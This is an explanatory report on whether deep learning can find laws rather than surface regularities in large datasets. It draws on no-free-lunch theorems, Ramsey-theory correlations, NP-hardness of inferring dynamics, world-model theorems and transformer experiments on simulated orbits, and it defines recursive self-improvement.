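# Whether deep learning can extract laws from large datasets, and how far systems built on it can improve themselves

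## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program called a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It underlies chatbots, programs that predict the shapes of proteins, and some weather forecasts. Because one method works on such different data, some of its developers think it does more than pick up patterns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2024 that deep learning can learn any kind of data, and in fact the "underlying 'rules'" that generate them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts Intelligence Age will bring next leap*. In a Nobel lecture the same year, Hassabis (2024), who runs Google DeepMind, conjectured that learning algorithms on ordinary, non-quantum computers can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature.

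People often add that a system this good at learning can go on to improve itself or its successors. Together, the two ideas form an argument with four premises.

1. Large datasets carry traces of the laws that produced them.
2. Deep learning at large scale finds those laws, and not only surface patterns.
3. A system that has found the laws performs well far beyond its training data.
4. People, or the system itself, can turn that performance into better data, better training methods or better successors, so improvement continues.

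The claim depends most on the premise that deep learning finds laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call a similar idea, that learning to predict sequences can uncover deeper truths, the field's "central presumption". But one premise can be true when another is false. A program that speeds up code by trial and error, keeping whatever passes the tests, can improve for a long time without finding any laws. And a system could find every law in its data and still be no use at designing its successor.

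### Where the claim comes from

The claim about data resembles a well-known earlier one but differs from it. Anderson (2008), in *The End of Theory*, an essay for *Wired*, argued that very large datasets were making the usual cycle of hypothesis, model and test obsolete. Google could translate between languages without "knowing" them. The biologist Craig Venter had sequenced DNA from seawater and found thousands of unknown species. He knew each one only as a statistical blip and had no idea what it looked like. "Correlation is enough," Anderson wrote. Both he and Altman put their faith in large amounts of data, but Anderson concluded that science could do without laws, while Altman claims that the machine finds them.

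Anderson's essay credited Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, with saying that one can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig called that a silly statement, denied having made it, and reported that Anderson later admitted to "going for a reaction". Norvig objected, more usefully, that every use of data relies on some theory. If a coin comes up heads 513 times in 1,000 flips, predicting about a 51% chance of heads on the next flip requires assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect the coin.

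The self-improvement part of the claim goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Good had described this mechanism by 1959. His 1965 guess that the first such machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up well.

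Good's argument doesn't specify how large each gain is, and whether there is an explosion depends on that. If each gain is half the previous one, the gains add up as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … and never pass 2, so improvement continues forever without an explosion. The argument also starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, and doesn't explain how a system that merely predicts well would become one.

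### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Large networks have billions of them. The formula takes in numbers that represent words, pixels or measurements, combines them in many layers, and produces other numbers. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first.

Training repeats three steps. First, the network makes a prediction for an example whose answer is already in the dataset. Next, a second formula, the loss, turns the gap between prediction and answer into a single number, which grows as the prediction gets worse. Finally, the training program works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

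new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how steeply the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The program updates all the weights at once, over and over, on different examples.

A language model is trained to predict the next word, which the text already contains, so nobody has to label the data. This is one reason the datasets can be so big. Given "The Moon orbits the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next in the text. If p was 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; if p was 0.9, it is about 0.11. For a network that predicts quantities, such as a planet's position, a common loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true values.

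The loss measures only prediction and has no term that rewards finding a law. If deep learning finds laws, it does so because they are a good way to lower the loss, or because something in the network or the training procedure favours them.

Most language models use a network design called the transformer, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The items, or tokens, may be words, pieces of words, or numbers sorted into bins. At each position, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions, giving more weight to some than to others. To write a whole sentence, the transformer predicts one token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats.

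A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Adapting can mean fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, or placing worked examples in the model's input. Vafa and colleagues cover both by defining a foundation model as anything that takes in a dataset and returns a prediction function. This makes the model a learner rather than a finished predictor, which is helpful for thinking about laws because a model that has found one ought to use it on a new task.

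### Regularities and laws

In this report, a *regularity* is any pattern in data that helps prediction, whether or not it holds outside that data. A *law* is a compact rule that generates the data and still holds in conditions the data did not cover.

The standard example is planetary motion, which Carroll (2008) used against Anderson in *What Good is a Theory?*. Early in the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found three relations in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's planetary records. Planets move in ellipses, the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the time T a planet takes to orbit the Sun is proportional to a^(3/2), where a is half the long axis of its ellipse. Later that century, Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force F = GMm/r², where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together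 with F = ma (force equals mass times acceleration), this yields all three relations.

For a circular orbit the third takes only a few lines. A planet that goes round a circle of radius r in time T has an acceleration of 4π²r/T² towards the centre. Newton's force gives it an acceleration of GM/r², since its own mass m cancels. Setting the two equal gives

T² = (4π²/GM) × r³

which is Kepler's relation, except that the constant now has a meaning. It depends on the mass of the central body, so the same formula works for the moons of Jupiter once M is Jupiter's mass. Newton's law also covers comets that swing past the Sun once on an open curve and never come back. It covers the tides, which arise largely because the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. Engineers use it to plan the paths of satellites. Kepler's ellipses give no help with tides at all.

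The cancelled mass shows one limit of the premise that large datasets carry traces of the laws behind them. Records of one light planet circling a heavy sun carry a trace of the law behind the orbit, but they don't reveal the planet's mass, and more data of the same kind won't either.

By these definitions, Kepler's ellipses are a regularity and Newton's rule is a law, though Kepler's relations are usually called "Kepler's laws". But whether a rule counts as a law depends on the range of conditions considered. Kepler's relations also fit Uranus and Neptune, which nobody had identified as planets in his day, and Newton's law gets Mercury's orbit very slightly wrong.

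Kepler's and Newton's rules both predict planets well, but *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes them as different computations. A Keplerian predictor fits an ellipse to all the past positions and continues along the curve. A Newtonian one works out the force from the most recent positions and calculates the next small step. The two can give nearly the same numbers on planetary data, so accurate predictions don't show which one a neural network is using. Liu and colleagues and Vafa's group both trained transformers on simulated orbits to look for the difference.

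One way to tell a law from a mere regularity is to change the test cases. Test cases are *in-distribution* when they resemble the training data, as when a network trained on thousands of simulated planets has to predict another planet from the same simulator. They are *out-of-distribution* when they don't, as with a comet on an open path or a system with two suns. Good in-distribution results show that a network has found a regularity, but they aren't evidence that it has found a law. The most direct source of that evidence is out-of-distribution tests, though these can be hard to interpret. A network can fail on a strange input for reasons that have little to do with the law, such as numbers larger than any it trained on, and when a model was trained on much of the internet, it is hard to be sure that any test is unlike the training data.

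### Inductive bias

The next number after 1, 2, 4 is 8 if each number doubles the last, or 7 if the gaps grow by one each time. Both rules fit the data, so something other than the data must make a learner answer 8. This is its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to settle on certain kinds of rule when several fit the data.

Every learning method has preconceptions, including those that seem to start from nothing. Norvig retells a story about two AI pioneers, Marvin Minsky and Gerald Sussman. Sussman, then a novice, was training a randomly wired network to play noughts and crosses. He explained that the wiring was random so that the network would have no preconceptions. Minsky shut his eyes. When Sussman asked why, Minsky replied, "So that the room will be empty." The random network did have preconceptions, but Sussman didn't know what they were.

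In a modern system the bias is spread over many design choices. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists several places where it can lie, including the way the system acquires data, the objective, the set of rules the network can express and the procedure that adjusts the weights. The premise that deep learning finds laws "given enough data" is therefore always incomplete, because the result also depends on these choices. If a network trained on orbits finds Newton's law, some of the credit may belong to the people who designed it.

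### World models

People who think language models have found deep structure often say that the models contain a "world model", a phrase with several meanings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers apply it to networks that predict how a system changes, to video generators, to learned simulators and to models that predict observations and actions together. In some of these uses, the phrase describes what a network is built to do, so a network built to simulate a room is a world model even if it is inaccurate.

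Here *world model* means an internal representation of a system's state and of how that state changes. For chess, the state is roughly where the pieces stand and whose turn it is, and the changes are the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues leave out the changes and define a world model as a mapping from each input to the state it describes. Different orders of moves that reach the same position map to the same state, so a model that tracks the state should treat them alike. Experimenters can test this from the model's outputs, without examining the network's internals.

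A network can have a world model in this sense without having found a law. It could store the state of a solar system correctly and update it with a set of rules of thumb that fail in another solar system. Training also doesn't aim directly at a world model. Zhu observes that nobody designed next-word prediction to teach a model how environments change, although the text it learns from is full of events, actions and their consequences. Whether learning to predict the next word produces a world model is an empirical question.

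### Four things people call self-improvement

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as a model repeatedly increasing its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. This broad definition is reasonable, but it covers processes with very different prospects. The useful question about each process is where its new information comes from.

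The simplest form of improvement is learning from more outside data. Someone gathers new text or measurements and trains the model on them. Yang and colleagues count this as self-improvement when the model picks the data, for instance by choosing which web pages to collect. That seems generous, because the content still comes from outside the model.

*Self-training* means training a model on outputs that it or a copy of it produced. For example, a language model might write ten solutions to each of a thousand problems, and the training program then trains the model on the best ones. The *verifier* identifies which solutions are best. It can be a proof checker, a test suite, an experiment or another model. Yang's definition allows verifiers and separate teacher models, so long as the loop runs by itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what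 the "self" in self-improvement refers to. The question matters for self-training because, if a proof checker rejects the bad solutions, part of what the model learns comes from the checker.

*Self-play* is self-training in which copies of a model compete with each other or set each other tasks. A chess program that plays against itself generates its own training games, and its opponent improves as it does. The rules of chess determine the winner without error and with negligible effort. Few activities outside games can be judged so easily and reliably.

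The last is AI systems doing AI research: writing training code, designing experiments, choosing data, proposing new methods. When the resulting systems go on to do the same for their own successors, the process is *recursive self-improvement*, the modern heir to Good's idea. AI companies already use their models for part of this work. Pu and colleagues set a stricter condition than most people do, and write it as two equations:

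h(t+1) = A(h(t), E(t+1)), with A working under the current bias B(t)

(B(t+1), U(t+1)) = U(t) applied to B(t), h(t+1) and F(t+1)

Here, h is what the system does on a task, A is the learning process, E is new experience, B is the inductive bias that governs learning, F is feedback, and U is the procedure that revises the bias. The count t goes up by one with each round of improvement.

Their example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. It might add an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first, which changes only h. Or it might change the rule that selects its training examples, so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. That changes B, and with it how later versions learn. Or it might change its method for revising such rules, say from adjusting one rule according to failure counts to searching over several candidate rules, and then use the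 new method in later rounds. That changes U, and Pu's group counts the process as recursive only when a system does this. The process can still include human approval. An agent that writes much of a laboratory's training code could greatly speed up the laboratory's work but would not meet this condition if people still decided how the next round of improvement works.

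## What mathematics says about learning laws from data

Mathematicians have proved several results about what a learner, neural or not, can learn from data. These results hold for networks of any size, so they are a good check on a claim that rests largely on scale. Most disputes about them are over whether the real world meets their assumptions.

### No free lunch

More than one rule fits any finite set of observations, and these rules give different predictions about what comes next. The philosopher David Hume raised this problem in the 18th century, and Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave it a mathematical form. His result, one of the "no-free-lunch theorems", concerns a learner's error on cases that weren't in its training data. Loosely, all learning algorithms have the same average error on those cases across all possible rules, and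 for any two algorithms A and B, there are as many rules under which A does better as rules under which B does.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and guesses each time whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible ways of guessing, because a guesser needs an answer for each of seven situations: no bowls yet, one good bowl, one bad bowl, and the four combinations of two bowls. A guesser that always answers "tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last, for a total of 12 mistakes in 24 guesses. The other 127 ways of guessing, including expecting each bowl to resemble the last one or to differ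 from it, give exactly the same counts.

The same thing happens when a learner trains on labelled examples. Suppose each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. After tasting six kinds, the learner can discard all but four rules. But those four give the two untasted kinds every possible pair of labels, so the learner has learned nothing about whether those two are tasty. Whatever it predicts, it will be right about both kinds under one rule, right about one kind under two rules, and wrong about both under the fourth.

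All this depends on giving every rule equal weight. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, that equal weights describe a universe in which learning is impossible, because the next label is a fifty-fifty guess however many examples the learner has seen. It is unsurprising that all learners perform equally well in such a universe.

Wolpert doesn't believe in equal weights either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the theorems as a tool and emphasizes the underlying formula more. The formula multiplies a learner's performance under each possible rule by the probability that the world follows that rule, then adds up the products to get the learner's expected performance.

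Suppose there are only two kinds of rule, smooth and jagged, and a learner gets 90% of new cases right under smooth rules and 10% under jagged ones. If 80% of real problems are smooth, its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If the two kinds are equally common, it is 50%, and if 80% of problems are jagged, it is 26%, which is worse than guessing. This is why Wolpert isn't satisfied by the reply that some rules are obviously more common than others in the real world. That is true, but it doesn't show that the more common rules are the ones a particular learner handles well.

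Wolpert's most awkward example is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data, testing several algorithms on it and keeping the best one. "Anti-cross-validation" means keeping the worst one instead. Averaged over all rules, the two methods do equally well. Because no scientist would use anti-cross-validation, Wolpert concludes that scientists share an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

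In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly don't. For a random string, the probability that some program at least k bits shorter than the string outputs it is at most 2^(1−k), so the chance of saving at least 21 bits is at most about one in a million. An average that weights all datasets equally is therefore mostly an average over data that can't be compressed appreciably. Goldblum and colleagues prove their own no-free-lunch theorem for such data, showing that no model of limited size does appreciably better than chance once the dataset is large enough.

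Goldblum's group used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections and tables of records far more than random labels would allow. They also found that networks tend towards simple rules. They rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into small images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, which still learned rules that worked on new cases. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences generated by short formulas. Untrained language models with random weights had a similar bias.

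A preference for compact rules is probably the best theoretical reason for optimism that deep learning finds laws. A law is by definition a compact rule, so a learner with this preference favors the right kind of rule. But the simplest rule that fits the data may still describe only a regularity, as an ellipse does for one planet's path. Wolpert would add that appealing to simplicity assumes a particular weighting of the possible rules. That seems right, though a lot of evidence supports the assumption.

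Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker version of the theorem that doesn't need equal weights. For any procedure that goes from data alone to conclusions, there is some problem on which it does badly and another procedure does well. So no learner is universal, and every learner needs an inductive bias. They add that in many standard methods the inductive bias is explicit, because the user supplies a set of candidate rules along with the data. Such a method is mathematically guaranteed to do about as well as the best candidate in the set. If the set doesn't include the law, more data will help the method find the best candidate but not the law.

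### Correlations that come from size alone

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) gave a mathematical reply to Anderson's slogan that correlation is enough. They argue that a large enough database must contain regular patterns purely because of its size.

Their argument uses Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about how big a collection has to be before some kind of order is unavoidable. In the classic example, any party of six guests includes three people who all know each other or three who are all strangers. If one guest is Ann, the other five split into people she knows and people she doesn't, and one of these groups has at least three members. Suppose she knows three. If any two of them know each other, those two and Ann are three mutual acquaintances. If no two of them do, the three are mutual strangers. The same reasoning works if there are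 three she doesn't know, with acquaintances and strangers swapped. Five guests aren't enough, because if they sit round a table and each knows only the two neighbours, neither kind of trio exists.

Nobody arranged the trio, and the host can learn nothing from it about the next party. Calude and Longo give a similar example for strings of digits. The eight-digit string 01100110 has no three equal digits that are evenly spaced. If a 0 is added, the first, fifth and ninth digits are all 0, and if a 1 is added, the third, sixth and ninth are all 1. All 512 strings of nine zeros and ones contain three evenly spaced equal digits. General theorems extend this to patterns of any length, and to relations among any number of items, provided the dataset is large enough. An analyst who came across evenly spaced events in a long record might mistake them for a law.

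"Large enough" can be enormous, though. For patterns in strings of zeros and ones, the best general bound that Calude and Longo quote is an exponential tower of five 2s with k + 9 at the top, where k is the length of the pattern. The size actually needed may be much smaller, but for long patterns the theorem doesn't show that any existing dataset is big enough.

Calude and Longo also argue that most correlations are spurious, meaning that they would appear in randomly generated data too, because nearly all long strings are random in the sense of being incompressible. For example, fewer than one in 10^82 strings of 2,048 bits can be compressed by 13.6%. This is correct for the set of all possible strings, but real databases aren't a fair sample of that set. Applying the result to real databases gives equal weight to every possible dataset, as Wolpert's average does, and Goldblum's compression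 results count against doing so.

A more practical version of the worry is that searching a database with many variables for correlations will turn up many false ones. Suppose a database has 1,000 variables that have nothing to do with each other. They form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. By a common standard, a correlation counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. About 5% of the unrelated pairs will therefore pass, giving roughly 25,000 false discoveries. Ten times as many variables would give about a hundred times as many false discoveries, or 2.5 million, so collecting more kinds of data makes this problem worse.

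One way to remove most of these chance correlations is to test them again on held-out data, meaning data that played no part in finding them. About 5% of the 25,000 would pass a second test by luck, leaving about 1,250, and a test on a third, fresh dataset would cut that to around 60. Another way is to collect more observations of each variable. This doesn't change the 5% pass rate, but it makes the chance correlations that pass weaker. With 100 observations per variable, a correlation needs a strength of about 0.2 to count as significant, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 10,000 observations it needs only about 0.02, so an analyst who ignores anything below 0.2 will discard practically all the chance correlations. Training a network on many examples and measuring its loss on examples it hasn't seen protects it from chance correlations in much the same way.

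Held-out data can't separate laws from regularities that are real but local, because they usually come from the same source as the training data and so test a model in-distribution. Calude and Longo describe a survey of 56,000 students in which heavier drinkers had lower grades. A fresh sample of students would very likely confirm this correlation, but it wouldn't show whether drinking lowers grades, struggling students drink more, or something else causes both. These explanations imply different outcomes if a university bans alcohol.

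Calude and Longo also examine prediction by analogy, in which a forecaster who knows no law looks for a past situation like the present one. In a large class of systems, almost every situation eventually recurs, but the average wait is one divided by the situation's probability. Suppose an urn holds 100 numbered balls, with an empty urn beside it. Every second, a random draw picks a number from 1 to 100, and that ball moves to the other urn. In the long run, each ball is equally likely to be in either urn, so the chance that all 100 are back in the first is 1 in 2^100, and the average wait is 2^100 seconds, about three trillion times the age of the universe. No archive could contain a match for most arrangements of the balls, but the rule that governs them fits in a sentence and applies to every arrangement, including those nobody has seen. For systems with many parts, large datasets can't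 replace something like a law, which makes it more important to know whether a network has found one.

Calude and Longo list successful uses of data analysis and object only to the idea that it can do without theory.

### When finding the equation takes too long

Even if the data determine a law, finding it may take too much computation. Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2012) prove in *Extracting Dynamical Equations from Experimental Data is NP-Hard* that this can happen however precise the measurements are. A dynamical equation, such as Newton's F = ma, is a rule for how a system's state changes from moment to moment. Experimenters usually have to infer this rule from snapshots of the system.

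A small case shows what the problem is. A lamp flickers at random between on and off, and someone who looks once an hour finds that it has changed state 20% of the time. Could a constant rate of switching, with no memory of the past, produce this? If the lamp switches in both directions at rate q, the probability that it is in the opposite state after t hours is

(1 − e^(−2qt)) / 2

Setting this equal to 0.2 at t = 1 gives q ≈ 0.26 per hour, so the answer is yes. If the lamp had been in the opposite state 90% of the time, the answer would be no, because the formula never goes above one half.

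The hourly figure of 20% is enough to predict the lamp on the hour, while the rate q also predicts it at half past, when the chance of a change is about 11%. Someone could therefore make the best possible predictions of every hourly snapshot without knowing the rule that connects them. For the lamp, calculating q from the hourly figure takes one line of algebra. For a system with many states, the snapshots give a large table of probabilities, and the "embedding problem" is to decide whether any set of constant rates could have produced it. The problem had been open for more than 70 years when Cubitt and colleagues showed that it and its quantum counterpart are NP-hard.

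NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", where "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists think P and NP are different. If they are, no method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly. The known exact methods typically take exponential time. For example, if the work doubles with each extra component, 10 components need about a thousand steps and 100 need about 10^30.

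Part of the difficulty is like working out how a wheel turned from a series of photographs. If the wheel has moved a quarter-turn between two pictures, it may have made 0.25, 1.25 or 2.25 turns. A complicated system can have many such hidden rotations, each with its own unknown number of full turns, and the possible combinations multiply. Taking photographs more often can help, but making them sharper doesn't.

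The result applies to neural networks too, since training one is a computation. But it is about the worst case, and a problem can be NP-hard while most of the instances people care about are easy. *More on the NP-hardness of inferring dynamics* (2012), a blog post that appeared soon afterwards, rejects the idea that the result dooms theoretical physics. When only a few parts of a system matter, the calculation is feasible, and the method in the proof can then find a very nearly correct equation. If no memoryless equation fits, either the data are wrong or the surroundings have a memory that the physicist needs to model. The post also conjectures that finding the equation may well be tractable for closed quantum systems, which don't exchange anything with their surroundings. This requires that their parts interact mainly with their neighbours, as is common in physics, and that the experimenter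 can choose when to take the snapshots. A reader commented under the post that mathematicians haven't given up even though no algorithm can decide every mathematical statement.

These replies are convincing for physics but slightly less so for the claim about large datasets, because a network trained on existing records can't choose the measurement times. The result doesn't refute Hassabis's conjecture, which covers only patterns found in nature, because the hard instances may not occur there.

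### What a competent agent has to know

The results so far are about how learning can fail. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must have learned if it succeeds. They conclude that any agent that does well at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals has an accurate model of its environment somewhere in its behaviour.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues assumes an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks one of at least two actions, and the next state is random, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of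 repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or was trained, except that it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

For each state s, action a and possible next state s′, the theorem gives a limit on the error in the model that one can read off from the agent's choices:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent. The number n is the greatest depth of goal the agent can handle, where depth is the number of steps the agent must complete in order. The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If δ = 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n.

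Suppose P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the bottom is 50 × 0.8 = 40. Their ratio is 0.0125, and its square root is about 0.11. So the agent's choices fix this probability to between about 0.39 and 0.61, which is fairly crude. Getting within 0.01 would take goals about 6,250 steps deep. But deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals of depth 5,001 must still encode the probability to within about 0.03.

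In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with probability P when pushed. The robot can raise its left arm first and succeed if the door opens at most 10 times in the next 50 pushes, or raise its right arm first and succeed if the door opens more than 10 times. A competent robot picks the likelier branch. The experimenter repeats the offer with 11 in place of 10, then 12, and so on, until the robot switches arms. If it switches at around 25, the door opens about half the time. The robot never has to push the door, because its choice of arm in each offer is enough to reveal its estimate of P. The error bound allows for a robot that performs somewhat below the optimum, which can choose wrongly when the two branches are almost equally likely.

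At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all concern the very next state can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the size of any of these probabilities, so a different method wouldn't help. The agent needs to know only which action is better. If pulling a lever opens the door more often than pushing does, the agent should pull, whether the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.89. Over many steps, knowing which action is better isn't enough, because the agent has to compare the probabilities of long sequences of outcomes.

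The standard is also weak for rare events. If P = 0.001, then with the same n = 51 and δ = 0.2 the permitted error is about 0.007, seven times the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible, or as several times more common than it is, and still meet the standard. That is a serious weakness if the event is a reactor fault. It also matters for finding laws, because a law and a rule of thumb often give different answers under unusual conditions.

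Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and recovered each agent's model from its choices. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank roughly as 1/√n, consistent with the formula. This is encouraging for real agents, whose abilities are uneven, although an environment with 20 states is very small.

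The original theorem required an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. Agents that choose at random must have a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two branches of a bet already does at least half as well as the best agent, and nothing can be learned from its choices. The guarantee is also looser for agents that randomise. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and goals of depth 101, the permitted error is about 0.13, compared with 0.08 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, bets between two sequences are enough, so the agent can be much less general than the original theorem required.

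The extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, which then never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so after its first move the agent can wander at random and will eventually have made all the attempts it needs. Only the first move requires judgement, and the agent has to know the odds to get it right. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result would fail, because an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be perfect at such goals and know nothing about the odds. A penalty for slowness might also break the result. The extension is real, but it doesn't show that an agent with limited observations will work out what it can't observe.

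Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study a more realistic kind of ignorance, in which an agent enters one of several environments without being told which. Suppose the same action opens a door in one building and locks it in another. If a good agent has to pass through that door in both, its memory on reaching the door must differ between the two buildings, and the better the agent, the less its memories in the two can overlap. Competence guarantees only the distinctions that affect the agent's choices, so the agent needn't distinguish environments that call for the same actions. To recover the local probabilities from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would do on an extra set of test goals.

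### Competence, bias and laws

Richens and colleagues don't explain how an agent becomes competent. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that data alone never determine what happens in cases the learner hasn't seen, so an agent can do well on new goals only if its inductive bias suits its environment. A larger dataset helps the agent choose among the rules it is inclined to consider, but it doesn't supply that inclination. It is also doubtful how much the examples a model generates for itself can add. Still, an agent that has broad competence must have learned something about how its environment works.

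That knowledge may still fall short of a law. The theorem recovers a table of probabilities for one environment, not a compact rule. A robot could know the odds that each door in its building will open without knowing why some of them stick. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other, until something interferes with one of them. Richens and Everitt had already proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model is closer to a law, but the evidence for it is harder to get because the agent must succeed after conditions have changed in many different ways.

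## Tests on planets, board games and arithmetic with known rules

Nobody has a full list of the rules behind English text or the weather, so it is hard to say whether a network trained on either has found them. So researchers also train networks on artificial worlds, such as simulated planets, board games and small sums. Because they chose the rule that generated the data, they can check whether the network has learned it. They can also generate as much data as they like and design test cases that differ from the training data in only one respect. But most of these networks are small and trained on only one artificial world, so the results may not apply to large language models.

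### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets. The orbits had shapes like those of known planets around other stars. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny compared with the sun's. To turn positions into tokens, the group divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next positions.

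The transformer predicted very well, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data. Its R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet stays put when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

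A rule that fits ellipses could do this as well as one that computes forces. Vafa's group devised a test called the inductive bias probe to tell which kind of rule the network had learned. The test builds on the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorem, that a learner's predictions for unseen cases reveal which rules it tends to learn.

1. The researchers specify the state that they think matters. For orbits, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
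2. They make many small datasets whose answers depend only on that state. For orbits they made 100 datasets of 100 examples, and the answers in each were a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. They give every copy the same new inputs, and check whether inputs with similar states get similar answers across the copies.
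5. They compare the result with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly.

The probe measures which inputs the network treats as alike. It doesn't score accuracy, because many answers can fit a small dataset. If the network had a bias towards Newton's mechanics, it would give nearly the same answer for two planets in nearly the same state, whatever the made-up quantity was. But the orbit network often gave different answers for very similar states, and similar answers for very different ones.

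Vafa's group then fine-tuned the network to predict the force. They first gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then ran a larger test on 9,000 simulated systems. They made this test fairly easy by including two labelled points from every test system and choosing test points that resembled the training data. Finally, they applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to the network's predictions in five random samples of solar systems. In the formulas below, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

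| Source of the predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
| --- | --- |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's formula in all five samples.

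All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so if its predictions had followed a compact formula, the searches should have agreed on it, as they did for the oracle. Their disagreement suggests that the predictions followed no such formula, at least within the length that the search allowed. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so it would be a mistake to treat the five results as laws stored in the network.

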